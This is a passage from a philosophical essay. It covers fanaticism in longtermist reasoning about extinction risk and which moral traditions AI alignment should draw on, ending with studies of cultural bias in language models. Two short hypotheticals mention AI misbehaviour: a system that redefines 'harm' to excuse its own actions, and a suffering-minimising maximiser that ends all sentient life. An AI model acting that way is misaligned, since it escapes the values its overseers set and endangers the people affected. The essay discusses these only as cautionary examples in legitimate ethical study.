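The table gives each rule's recommendation in Long-Shot Utopia, and then in the version with a 1 per cent chance that utopia comes about anyway. For bounded utility, 100 million lives here halve the gap to the ceiling, and risk weighting uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². The thresholds for ignoring small chances are well above 10⁻¹⁸ and below 1 per cent.

| Rule | Long-Shot Utopia | With a 1% baseline | Main costs |
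|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Research | Research | Fanatical |
| Bounded utility | Charity | Charity | Can prefer a tiny chance of one life to near-certainty of 10⁶⁰ |
| Ignoring improbable states or outcomes | Charity | Depends on how we describe them | Can ignore everything if we describe outcomes finely |
| Ignoring the tails | Charity | Research | Allows most real long shots; pays for nothing |
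| Ignoring tiny chances of making a difference | Charity | Charity | Violates stochastic dominance; choices depend on the starting point |
| Quantile discounting | Charity | Charity | Circular preferences |
| Risk weighting | Charity | Research | Still fanatical; may favour extinction |
| Constrained Permissivism | Either | Either | Little guidance; gives up Anteriority |
| Weighing theories by confidence, with more than one in a million in expected value | Research | Research | Theories we barely believe can decide what we do |

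## Checking whether preventing extinction is a long shot

The donor's one-in-a-trillion chance was an illustration. Fanaticism is a fair objection to longtermism only if the chances longtermists act on are that small. It is easy to confuse three probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that one donor's money prevents it, and that a whole society's money prevents it. A catastrophe can be fairly likely even if each donor has only a minute chance of preventing it.

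### How likely a catastrophe is

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) collects several published estimates of the risk. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, but this includes anything that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, not only extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees gave 50 per cent for this century. Tarsney reports this as the chance that humanity does not survive, while other philosophers report it as the chance that civilisation collapses, which many people might live through.

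In 2023, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to estimate the risk of extinction. They brought together 80 specialists in particular risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. After long debate, the median specialist still gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction before 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. It isn't obvious which group to believe, because the specialists chose to work on these dangers and the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve much sooner.

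Even a 1 per cent risk of extinction is a hundred times Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, so someone who ignores small probabilities should still take extinction seriously, though she may reasonably ignore her own effect on it.

### What money can change

Estimates of that effect are rarer and weaker. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie supposed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from biotechnology over the next century. The same year, Benjamin Todd estimated that $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point, for example from 4 to 3 per cent.

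To make the biosecurity figure comparable, Tarsney starts from the superforecasters' 1 per cent and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. The $250 billion then lowers the total risk by

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

If every dollar lowers the risk by the same amount, $1 million lowers it by one in 25 billion. The table shows what the donor's money would achieve under each estimate.

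| Source of the estimate | Cut in risk from $1 million | People now alive saved | Lives saved if 10¹⁷ are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's original assumption | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100,000 |
| Tarsney's cautious calculation | 1 in 25 billion | 0.3 | 4 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, for AI safety | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 billion |
| Todd | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10 billion |

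If Todd is right, the donor need not care about the far future to favour preventing extinction, because her $1 million would save almost three times as many living people as the vitamins would. But his figure is 2,500 times Tarsney's, and nobody can test either. Tarsney says such numbers involve even more guesswork than estimates of the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie stipulated the 1 per cent reduction rather than measuring it, and the assumption that every dollar achieves equally much was made for convenience.

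Tarsney also looks for indirect evidence that very large benefits are not absurdly improbable. By one estimate, Norman Borlaug's work on crop yields saved more than a billion people from starvation. Viktor Zhdanov is credited with starting the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which had killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. These cases show that one person can sometimes do enormous good. They are less helpful to a donor, who has to identify such people in advance.

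On these estimates, a society that spends hundreds of billions changes the risk by between one in 100,000 and one in 40. That whole range is above one in 144,768, Condorcet's threshold for taking a probability into account. In every row of the table, a single donor's chance of preventing extinction is below Condorcet's threshold but well above Monton's, which is one in two quadrillion. So the charge of fanaticism is weak against a government's decision to fund biosecurity and stronger against a single donor's.

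Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge partly by pointing to what a society can do. According to an online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper on fanaticism, they also cite his arguments and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance. A reader commenting on that summary noticed that even if fanaticism is true, longtermists still have to show that the actual prize is large enough, since the square-root rule is fanatical and still favours the vitamins.

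### A constant risk of 10 per cent a century

The last column of the table assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, 10¹⁷ more lives will follow. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He grants the total view and expected value theory, so he challenges longtermists on their own terms.

He begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of completing the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of completing two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected value of the future:

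*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 10 per cent a century, this comes to nine centuries. Humanity has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about one chance in 38,000 of surviving a hundred. At 10 billion lives a century, the expected future contains 90 billion lives.

Suppose the donor's grant prevents an extinction that would have happened this century. It secures this century and the nine we can expect after it, or 100 billion lives. One trillionth of that is 0.1 lives, compared with 286 for the vitamins. She would get the same 0.1 by discounting welfare at 0.1 per cent a year, but here she has given every life its full weight. Even if she could remove all of this century's risk, she would gain only one expected century, because humanity would face the same risk in the next.

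High estimates of risk therefore reduce the value of the donor's grant, although longtermists often use them to argue for such grants. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the same one-in-a-trillion cut is worth 0.05 lives, and at 1 per cent it is worth a whole life. A longtermist can answer that a large risk may be easier to reduce. If a given sum always removes the same *fraction* of the risk, its value in this model doesn't depend on how high the risk is, so a high estimate neither weakens nor strengthens the case for the grant.

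Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more. At 10 per cent risk, the donor's grant is worth 1 life if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, 19 lives if it grows with the square of that number, and 541 if it grows with the cube. Value could grow with the cube if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, since the volume settled would grow with the cube of the distance travelled. But the expansion would have to start now. Most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then fall. In one projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are born, even if no catastrophe wipes us out. On that projection, the grant is worth at most 0.03 lives.

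*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme. They had assumed that Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years and that the programme would reduce biological risk throughout that time. Thorstad includes the other risks humanity faces and counts only the programme's reduction of risk in this century. The table uses his formula with a total risk of 10 per cent a century. For comparison, he puts the cost of good global health programmes at about $100 per year of life saved.

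| Chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per life-year | Cost with 10% total risk, reduced only this century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 to $500 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18,000 to $50,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31,000 to $1.6 million |

Biosecurity looks better than global health in most cases with the original figures, but in none with the corrected ones. The three ranges come from different methods of estimating the same risk, so the enormous spread between them is also a reason to distrust any single figure.

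Thorstad finds a related problem in a calculation by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. But to have even a millionth of a per cent chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in *every* century. The donor made the same mistake at the start when she estimated that her grant would be worth 100,000 lives. That estimate depends on raising the chance of a billion-year future by a trillionth, which no grant she makes this century could do if the risk stays at 10 per cent a century.

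### If the danger passes

The best reply is that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a species becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its technology, and that those that survive will be much safer. Longtermists call this dangerous period the time of perils.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in this century and the next, then drops permanently to one in 100,000 a century. If the donor's grant prevents extinction now, humanity survives this century and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next, which would be followed by about 100,000 safe centuries. That future is worth about 900 trillion lives, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth 900. The table shows how many lives her grant is worth if the danger lasts longer or falls less.

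| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 9 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 50 centuries | 0.2 | 6 | 57 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance all year. If both could expect a long life once the danger passed, it makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

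So for the grant to do more good than the vitamins, the danger has to fall soon, and to a very low level. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at one in 10,000 per century. If humanity removed every other risk after two centuries, the grant would be worth 90 lives, still less than the vitamins.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details. Thorstad points out, for example, that uniting the world under one government would not greatly increase the incentive to prevent extinction. China and India each contain over 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either country's government does.

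In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most, engineered pandemics and hostile AI, come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

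Others hope that settling other planets will protect us. This would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a machine that had taken control of Earth. He deliberately doesn't consider whether an advanced AI system might itself end the dangerous period by managing the remaining risks. Many longtermists take this possibility seriously, so his case is incomplete.

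They also don't need to show that the danger will pass. The donor's original grant would match the vitamins if she were only about 0.3 per cent confident that surviving this century would lead to 10¹⁷ lives. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give the time of perils a probability below, say, 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, her original grant would be worth 100 lives, and a grant with his cautious one-in-25-billion effect would be worth 4,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that nobody should be nearly certain that humans will or won't survive for a billion years, and concludes that longtermists don't need to appeal to tiny probabilities. That may be true of humanity's chance of a long future, but the donor's chance of bringing one about is still tiny.

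Longtermists can also take this reply too far. Bostrom estimated that if we settled most of the reachable universe, it could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Tarsney notes that if we give this future one chance in a billion billion, surviving the century is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation, whatever we think about the likelier futures. A longtermist who argues this way has answered Thorstad by accepting something very close to fanaticism. To avoid that, she needs evidence for a credence of a few per cent, and the arguments Thorstad reviews don't provide much.

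A different objection is that we cannot foresee the long-run effects of our actions. In Thorstad's example, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. He adds that if longtermists' models left out three important factors, they have probably left out others, so this objection may apply even to preventing extinction.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

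If the donor does think her grant has the higher expected value, she may still hope to justify buying the vitamins with a more cautious theory of risk. Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) that she often can't, because our uncertainty about good and bad things we cannot affect makes many long shots stochastically dominant, and on nearly every theory of risk a stochastically dominant option is better.

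Suppose, for example, that the number of good lives elsewhere is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. We can either add one life for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of adding 1,000. How much does each option raise the chance that the total reaches 500?

- The sure life makes the difference only if there are exactly 499 lives elsewhere, so it raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points.
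- The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and there are fewer than 500 lives elsewhere, so it raises the chance by 0.01 × 49.9, or about 0.5 percentage points.

The long shot does better at most levels, though not at totals of 100 or less, because the background is rarely that low. Tarsney's result therefore requires a background without a sharp lower limit, where extreme values become improbable only slowly. Under such conditions, and if the prize is enormous, the long shot dominates when its probability is greater than roughly

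sure lives ÷ spread of the background,

where the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of what we think the background might be worth. For the donor's original grant, this spread would have to be 286 trillion lives. For a grant with Tarsney's cautious estimate it would have to be about 7 trillion, and with Todd's about 3 billion. If surviving the century has only a 1 per cent chance of leading to an enormous future, each of these numbers is a hundred times larger.

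Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is that great. We don't know how good past people's lives were, or how many people have ever lived, even to the nearest billion or so. Including animals makes the uncertainty much greater, because estimates of vertebrate numbers differ by several powers of ten and we don't know whether most of these animals had lives worth living. He counts an average vertebrate as worth at least a ten-thousandth of a human. On his figures, the published estimates of what money can achieve fall on both sides of the threshold, but he expects a careful analysis to find that preventing extinction dominates.

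If he is right, the donor cannot justify choosing the vitamins by capping utility or ignoring the tails, and even his own permissive view will leave her little freedom in practice. Only a rule that violates stochastic dominance, such as Barrett's rule of ignoring tiny chances of making a difference, would still favour the vitamins. Many people will find it odd that the choice depends on how prehistoric fish fared, which is the complaint behind Wilkinson's Egyptology objection. The argument also assumes that we should add up welfare impartially wherever it occurs, which someone who rejects the total view has no reason to accept.

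The argument also doesn't answer Thorstad. Background uncertainty makes cautious rules favour whichever option has the higher expected value. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, the donor's original grant is worth 0.1 lives, so the same uncertainty is a reason to buy the vitamins.

Tarsney also proves that dominance has a limit. However uncertain we are about the background, some probabilities are so small that no prize makes a long shot dominate. He imagines someone who feels well but might conceivably be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If enough future lives are at stake, maximising expected value could require her to give up restaurants and concerts for good and wear full protective equipment to work. Her chance of preventing extinction is so small compared with what she would give up that stochastic dominance is unlikely to require the sacrifice, and on his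 view she may refuse it.

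## Choosing the moral traditions an AI system should answer to

The donor has mostly compared her options by expected value. Many researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right aims and respect the right values, think about their subject in the same way. In a 2020 talk, Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, said these researchers draw on a "relatively narrow set of philosophical perspectives" common in effective altruism and computer science, and argued that non-Western philosophy could help with problems the field had not solved.

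The two most relevant habits Zhi Xuan described are that alignment researchers tend to equate rationality with maximising expected value and tend to judge actions by their outcomes. Zhi Xuan based this on a self-described subjective impression of the work that one newsletter and one online forum had highlighted. Firmer figures exist for the neighbouring field of AI ethics. *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics* (Ziesche, 2023) reports that a 2020 inventory of 167 sets of AI ethics guidelines included 15 from Asia and one from Africa. These figures indicate where guidelines are written but don't measure which philosophy alignment researchers rely on.

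### Values as preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops the talk's complaint into a detailed argument against what it calls the preferentist approach, which it divides into four claims.

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility.
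- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Few researchers defend all four, but most methods rely on at least two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people preferred.

We can test these claims on one case. A 78-year-old widow has an AI care assistant at home that reads her post aloud, reminds her to take her pills and talks with her. A letter arrives saying that she has cancer. Her son, who set up the assistant, asks it to hide the letter and, if she asks, to tell her the tests were clear. He thinks the news would spoil the time she has left.

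If the assistant serves the son, the third claim tells it to lie. If it serves the mother, it has to work out what she prefers from what she does. The most common model for this says that the probability of a person choosing *c* is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *c*),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose that hearing her results is worth one unit more to her than not hearing them. She will then ask about them with a probability of 50 per cent if β is 0, 73 per cent if β is 1 and over 99 per cent if β is 5. The assistant reasons backwards from her behaviour. If she has not asked for weeks, it concludes that she would rather not know. But she may be frightened, or she may expect the doctor to phone.

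More observations would not necessarily help, because reversing the sign of both β and her utilities leaves every probability the same. A woman who reliably gets what she wants therefore looks identical to one who reliably chooses the opposite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that we cannot rule out the absurd explanation even by preferring simpler ones. They would have AI systems give more weight to choices people make after long thought, and assume that people use their limited time and attention sensibly.

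Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent what someone values. Many systems score a course of action by adding up a reward for each moment. If an AI assistant promised last spring to pass on any bad news, staying silent now breaks that promise, but a reward that depends only on today's situation won't reflect this unless the designers included the promise in their description of the situation. Some choices may have no correct score. They imagine someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country with no political freedom. If she valued the two equally, an extra £100 in the rich country would decide it. Most people would still be torn, which no pair of scores can represent.

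A preference also leaves out the reason behind it. If the mother wants to know her results so that she can plan, her wish may not extend to news she can do nothing about, but it does if her reason is that she hates being deceived. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps: people judge the options by separate standards such as honesty and kindness, weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

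The fourth claim relies on aggregation. Suppose the son and his sister each want to hide the diagnosis with a strength of 4, and their mother wants to know with a strength of 7. Adding these preferences gives 8 to 7 for hiding it, so the assistant deceives her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace this sum with standards suited to an AI system's role, which its stakeholders would negotiate and agree on. A care assistant would then have different duties from a search engine.

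A preferentist could answer some of this criticism with richer models, which might include the mother's preferences about how people treat her. But a better model of her preferences doesn't settle whether her children may outvote her. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that the usual ways of training language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when developers set out to include many points of view.

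### Fair principles for people who disagree

People with different moral views find it hard to agree on a standard, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats this as the central problem. Gabriel, the philosopher who pressed the objection from justice against effective altruism, wrote the paper at DeepMind, an AI laboratory.

Gabriel questions the idea that engineers can first learn how to align a system and later give it whatever values they like. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits utilitarianism, which also maximises a quantity over time, better than it suits theories based on rights. Designers can add rights as limits on how the system pursues its reward, but he notes that the most promising method satisfies such limits only approximately. Engineers who choose a training method may therefore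 already be favouring one moral theory.

A system also can't simply learn ethics from what people do, because people may be mistaken and somebody has to decide whose behaviour to include. Gabriel concludes that we should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory to put into machines. He considers three ways to find them. We could start from what most traditions already endorse, such as human rights. We could ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who they would turn out to be. Or we could combine people's actual views by voting or deliberation.

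People who did not know whether they would be the parent or the child would probably want patients to say in advance who should hear bad news first. That is a good rule for designers, but it does not help an assistant whose owner has never stated a preference.

### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a group of ethical ideas from sub-Saharan Africa, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz uses such ideas to argue that AI systems should not maximise utility. He thinks any long-lasting tradition has probably learned something that outsiders have missed, but he doesn't think African values are right for Africa just because Africans hold them, since majorities can be wrong.

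Metz gives four reasons and illustrates each with a machine. People have a dignity that forbids using them merely as a means, so a self-driving car may not run over a pedestrian to get two dying passengers to hospital in time. Peoples have rights as groups, so an automated weapon should help a small nation resist enslavement even if the enslavers are numerous and gain more than the victims lose. We owe more to our families, so a household robot should save its owner's old, sick mother before a young, healthy visitor. Finally, we may sacrifice ourselves for others even when that lowers total welfare. A hungry mother may give her food to her son though she would benefit more from it, and she may tell her robot to rescue him first in a fire.

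The argument about families works best for a machine that belongs to one household. Metz extends it to a hospital, where he thinks a doctor's nursing robot should not neglect her long-standing patient for another doctor's patient with slightly greater needs. If every robot followed that rule, patients with no regular doctor would come last everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the dignity he says everyone has.

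Other writers apply Ubuntu to institutions. According to Ziesche, Sabelo Mhlambi starts from the idea that people are communal beings and wants to use it to limit the harm done by automated decisions, while Arthur Gwagwa and colleagues want AI ethics to give more weight to harmony, consensus and the common good. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a critical review of this literature, criticises many authors for praising such values without showing how they would change any decision. It makes an exception for work on privacy. The usual view is that my data are mine and I may consent to their use, but on a relational view my consent is not enough, because my data also reveal things about other people.

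### Confucian ethics

For Confucians, much of what matters lies in relationships, such as those between parent and child, and in how well people fulfill their roles within them. People become good through self-cultivation, a lifelong practice in which *li*, or ritual propriety, plays a large part. *Li* includes both grand ceremonies and ordinary manners, such as how a son sits down with his mother to give her bad news.

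Zhi Xuan drew a lesson for alignment from this. Game theorists usually explain social norms as ways for people with existing preferences to coordinate. On one reading of Confucius, norms come first and shape what individuals value. A bow may be only a convention, but without such conventions nobody could express reverence or recognise it. On this view, a system that begins by learning each person's preferences and then balances them would be starting in the wrong place. It would need to learn how people acquire norms through instruction, imitation and practice.

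ArtsJournal's *Can The Artificial Intelligence Field Learn From Non-Western Philosophies?* quotes the technology ethicist Pak-Hang Wong on the dominance of Western values in AI ethics. Wong has proposed ritual as a way for people to keep up moral skills that machines might otherwise erode. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler have argued that we should give robots a part in our rites instead of rights. On views like these, an AI care assistant should help a son have a difficult conversation rather than take it over, because having it is part of being a son.

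### Buddhist ethics

Buddhists aim to free sentient beings from suffering. According to Ziesche, Soraj Hongladarom proposed in 2020 that AI ethics make this a leading goal and that everyone who works on AI keep cultivating themselves to reach it. In 2022 Thomas Doctor and colleagues proposed a design principle based on the bodhisattva, who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all beings. Under this principle, a system would become more intelligent as it cared about more beings.

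A programmer might translate the Buddhist goal as "minimise total suffering". The resulting AI would be another maximiser, and it would be dangerous because it could succeed by ending all sentient life. The translation would also be a poor reading of Buddhism, which forbids killing. Still, the example shows that borrowing a value from another tradition does not remove the problem with maximising it.

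Buddhists also deny that anyone has a permanent self. Ziesche reports an argument by Goodman that worries about privacy are therefore misplaced, because there is no fixed person to protect. The same reasoning would dismiss worries about theft, because a wallet would have no fixed owner. Yet stealing the wallet would still cause distress, and so would reading the mother's medical letters to her neighbours.

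### Hindu and Islamic proposals

*Dharma* is a Sanskrit word for duty and right action. In a 2021 proposal that Ziesche summarises, an action accords with *dharma* only if its motive, its means and its consequences are all righteous. A company might have good intentions and still fail this test because it trained its system on poor data. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, uses the narrower idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or duties particular to a context. He objects to aligning every language model with a single absolute morality and wants communities to be able to bring in their own.

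Ziesche also describes an Islamic framework by Amana Raquib and colleagues (2022), based on the *maqāṣid*, or purposes, of Islamic law. It ranks essentials (religion, life, progeny, property and intellect) above lesser needs, and those above desirable extras. Of the proposals here, this comes closest to a procedure a programmer could follow, because it has an order of priority. But the essentials can conflict with one another, and the ranking does not determine which should take priority when they do.

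### Answering the son

The answers in this table are inferences from each view.

| View | What has value | What the assistant should do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined preferences | Satisfied preferences | Lie, if the children's wishes outweigh hers | Whose preferences count |
| Ubuntu | Dignity and communal relationships | Refuse to lie and bring the family together | How she can take part without learning the news |
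| Confucian | Roles, ritual and self-cultivation | Help the son to tell her | Whether a good son may shield his mother |
| Buddhist | Freedom from suffering | Usually tell her, gently | Whether compassion can justify a lie |
| Hindu | Right motive, means and consequences | Refuse to lie | Whether silence is also a wrong means |
| Islamic | Five essentials, ahead of comfort | Tell her if an essential depends on it | What to do if none does |

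The Ubuntu answer includes the practice of sitting together until everyone agrees, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Metz's work. That suits most family disputes, but the mother cannot discuss whether to hear the news without learning that there is some. The relational view of privacy helps a little. If the cancer is hereditary, her daughter also has a claim to know, but neither child gains a right to keep it from the patient.

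Buddhist teaching can support either side. Buddhists try to give up false speech, but in a parable from the *Lotus Sutra* a father gets his children out of a burning house by promising them carts he does not have. The parable supports a lie that saves her, and this lie would not save her if she needs treatment. The Islamic ranking also gives its clearest answer when she needs treatment, since her life may depend on agreeing to it. The ranking's concern for property is relevant too if she has debts to settle. If she is close to death and her affairs are in order, the answer is much less certain.

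None of the five traditions treats the son's instruction as enough or adds up the family's wishes. They also leave a machine's own position undecided, which matters because a son, a nurse and a priest have different duties to a dying woman. The traditions developed without anything like a care assistant, so somebody has to decide which of the three it most resembles.

### Objections to borrowing from other traditions

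Critics complain that the label "non-Western" groups unlike things together, and the table supports them. The table also hides disagreement within each row. In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu warn that treating "Global South users" as having one set of values hides differences among the people the label is meant to include. A well-paid programmer and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may want very different things from AI. Metz reasonably defends labels like "African" by using the word for values that have long been prominent in a region, even if some Africans don't hold them and some people elsewhere do.

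In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) denies that cultures are sealed units. He examined a database of over 100 statements of AI principles from around the world and found that they converge on themes such as fairness, privacy and safety. The finding rests on his own reading of the database's keywords, and he notes that many of the documents echo one another. Agreement on the word "fairness" may also hide a dispute, since he thinks Confucians reach it through harmony and Western liberals through equal rights.

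Others ask what these traditions add to Western philosophy, which already has virtue ethics, which focuses on character, and the ethics of care, which focuses on relationships. Ziesche unintentionally strengthens this objection. He judges seven of ten non-Western concepts fully compatible with Western AI ethics, but he reaches this result partly by translating them into familiar terms. For instance, *mauri* is a Māori idea of the force of life in all things, but in his table he turns it into a reminder that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Metz concedes that Kantians can accept two of his four arguments, those from dignity and self-sacrifice. Even his case about the robot and the owner's mother relies on a kind of agent-relative reason that Western philosophers have defended for decades.

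One answer is that the same verdict can rest on different reasons, and the reasons matter in new cases. *The Polymathics of AI Ethics* (Venegas Obando, 2025) gives the example of a lost wallet, which Kant, Mengzi and Daoist thinkers reason about quite differently. Another answer is that agreement between traditions that developed largely apart is some evidence that they are right. Both replies are fair, but the objection still changes what Zhi Xuan's original claim amounts to. Alignment researchers' narrowness need not come from their being Western, since someone who had read only Aristotle, Kant and the ethics of care could find most of the same faults in preferentism.

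A more serious worry is that talk of harmony serves whoever is in charge. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels contrasts a Chinese view of people as embedded in a community with Silicon Valley's individualism. He also quotes China's internet regulator, which in 2023 required generated content to embody "core socialist values" and not undermine state power. The same worry applies to smaller communities. Afrika Techno Policy describes work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can marginalise women. Hindu duties have often depended on caste, so a system that learned particular duties from existing practice could also learn caste discrimination. In the widow's house, an assistant told to preserve family harmony would probably take its idea of harmony from the son, because he gives the instructions.

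Defenders can point out that Mensah and van Wynsberghe use African feminist ethics to correct Ubuntu, so the tradition can produce its own critics. Metz's group rights also include a people's right to resist domination. Individualist principles have not protected everyone either. Zhang and Lu cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials' automated risk assessments disproportionately targeted immigrant families. These replies show that the traditions do not have to serve the powerful. They are less reassuring about AI systems, because the company or government that trains a model also chooses which interpretation of harmony it learns, and people who hold a dissenting interpretation need some way to influence that choice.

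Some alignment researchers object to choosing moral traditions for AI at all. They think the urgent problem is to build systems that carry out a specific task as we meant it, which does not require anyone to define the good. A system that tries to maximise the good needs an almost perfect definition of it, whereas one that follows common sense can tolerate small errors. In their view, alignment needs philosophy made for the purpose, which Buddhist scriptures are no more likely to contain than Hume's work is. From the other side, Kasirzadeh (2024) observes in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* that papers about including many people's values show little concern with safety.

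The point is persuasive for technical problems. For example, Zhi Xuan discussed what a system should do when it revises its picture of the world and the concepts in its goal no longer fit. Madhyamaka Buddhists hold that all our concepts are conventional and that we should adopt those that best relieve suffering. This suggests treating the revision of those concepts as a choice with a purpose. But it doesn't show engineers how to make that choice safe, and a system free to redefine "harm" might do so in a way that excused any of its own actions.

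The case of the widow shows the limits of the objection. The assistant understands exactly what the son has asked it to do, but doing it would be wrong, or at least doubtful. Zhi Xuan replied that common sense includes moral sense, so a system with common sense must have some moral sense too. Purpose-built philosophy may keep the assistant from misunderstanding its instructions, but its designers still need a view about when it should refuse them.

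### New constraints or new foundations

Designers can use these traditions in two ways. They can keep a system that maximises something and add constraints, such as a ban on lying to patients or extra weight for family members, or they can change what the system is for. Metz's examples mostly work as constraints. Zhi Xuan's Confucian argument supports changing the system's purpose, because if norms shape preferences, then preferences are the wrong place to start looking for values.

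Suppose the donor asks an AI adviser whether to save 286 children or fund the extinction grant. An adviser that maximises expected lives within constraints taken from Ubuntu will still recommend the grant. Neither option uses anyone merely as a means, threatens a people's rights or takes anything from her family, so the adviser simply chooses 100,000 expected lives over 286. An adviser that starts from relationships has no reason to calculate the 100,000. It might still care about later generations, since some African thinkers include ancestors and descendants in the community, but it would ask what the living owe them rather than how many there might be.

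Philosophers disagree about whether a tradition can supply constraints without its foundations. Metz uses African ideas of dignity but sets aside the belief, common in the tradition, that dignity comes from a vital force that God has placed in everything. *How not to ground an African moral theory* (Flikschuh 2025) contests his refusal to base ethics on metaphysics. Flikschuh argues that he does metaphysics himself when he derives people's moral status from properties that give them value, and she asks whether he rejects all metaphysical foundations or only African ones.

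Her question raises a problem for anyone who also accepts Gabriel's argument, because the more of its own metaphysics a tradition keeps, the harder it is for other people to accept its principles as fair. An atheist can agree that the assistant should not lie to the widow, but not that a divine energy is the reason. Principles that everyone can accept will tend to be constraints, without the beliefs that once explained them.

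Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial solution. Instead of aligning one system with all of humanity, they would let different systems follow different standards, each agreed on by the people it affects. A Confucian family and a secular one could then have different care assistants. This works better between households than within one. If the widow is a Buddhist and her son is not, they still have to decide, before the letter arrives, which of them the assistant should answer to.

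## Testing whether those traditions change what AI systems do

A Confucian family can have a Confucian care assistant only if developers can build one. Researchers have begun to study whether they can, using language models, the systems behind most AI assistants. They have mostly given models survey questions, which is easy but shows only how a model answers questions about values. A few have tested whether moral principles change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

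### Whose values models express by default

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared language models with people around the world on psychological tests. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance fell quickly with distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70).

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, using ten questions from international values surveys. The latest version of their study covers five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. They placed the models and 107 countries and territories on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance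 and gender equality. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed on the traditional-secular axis.

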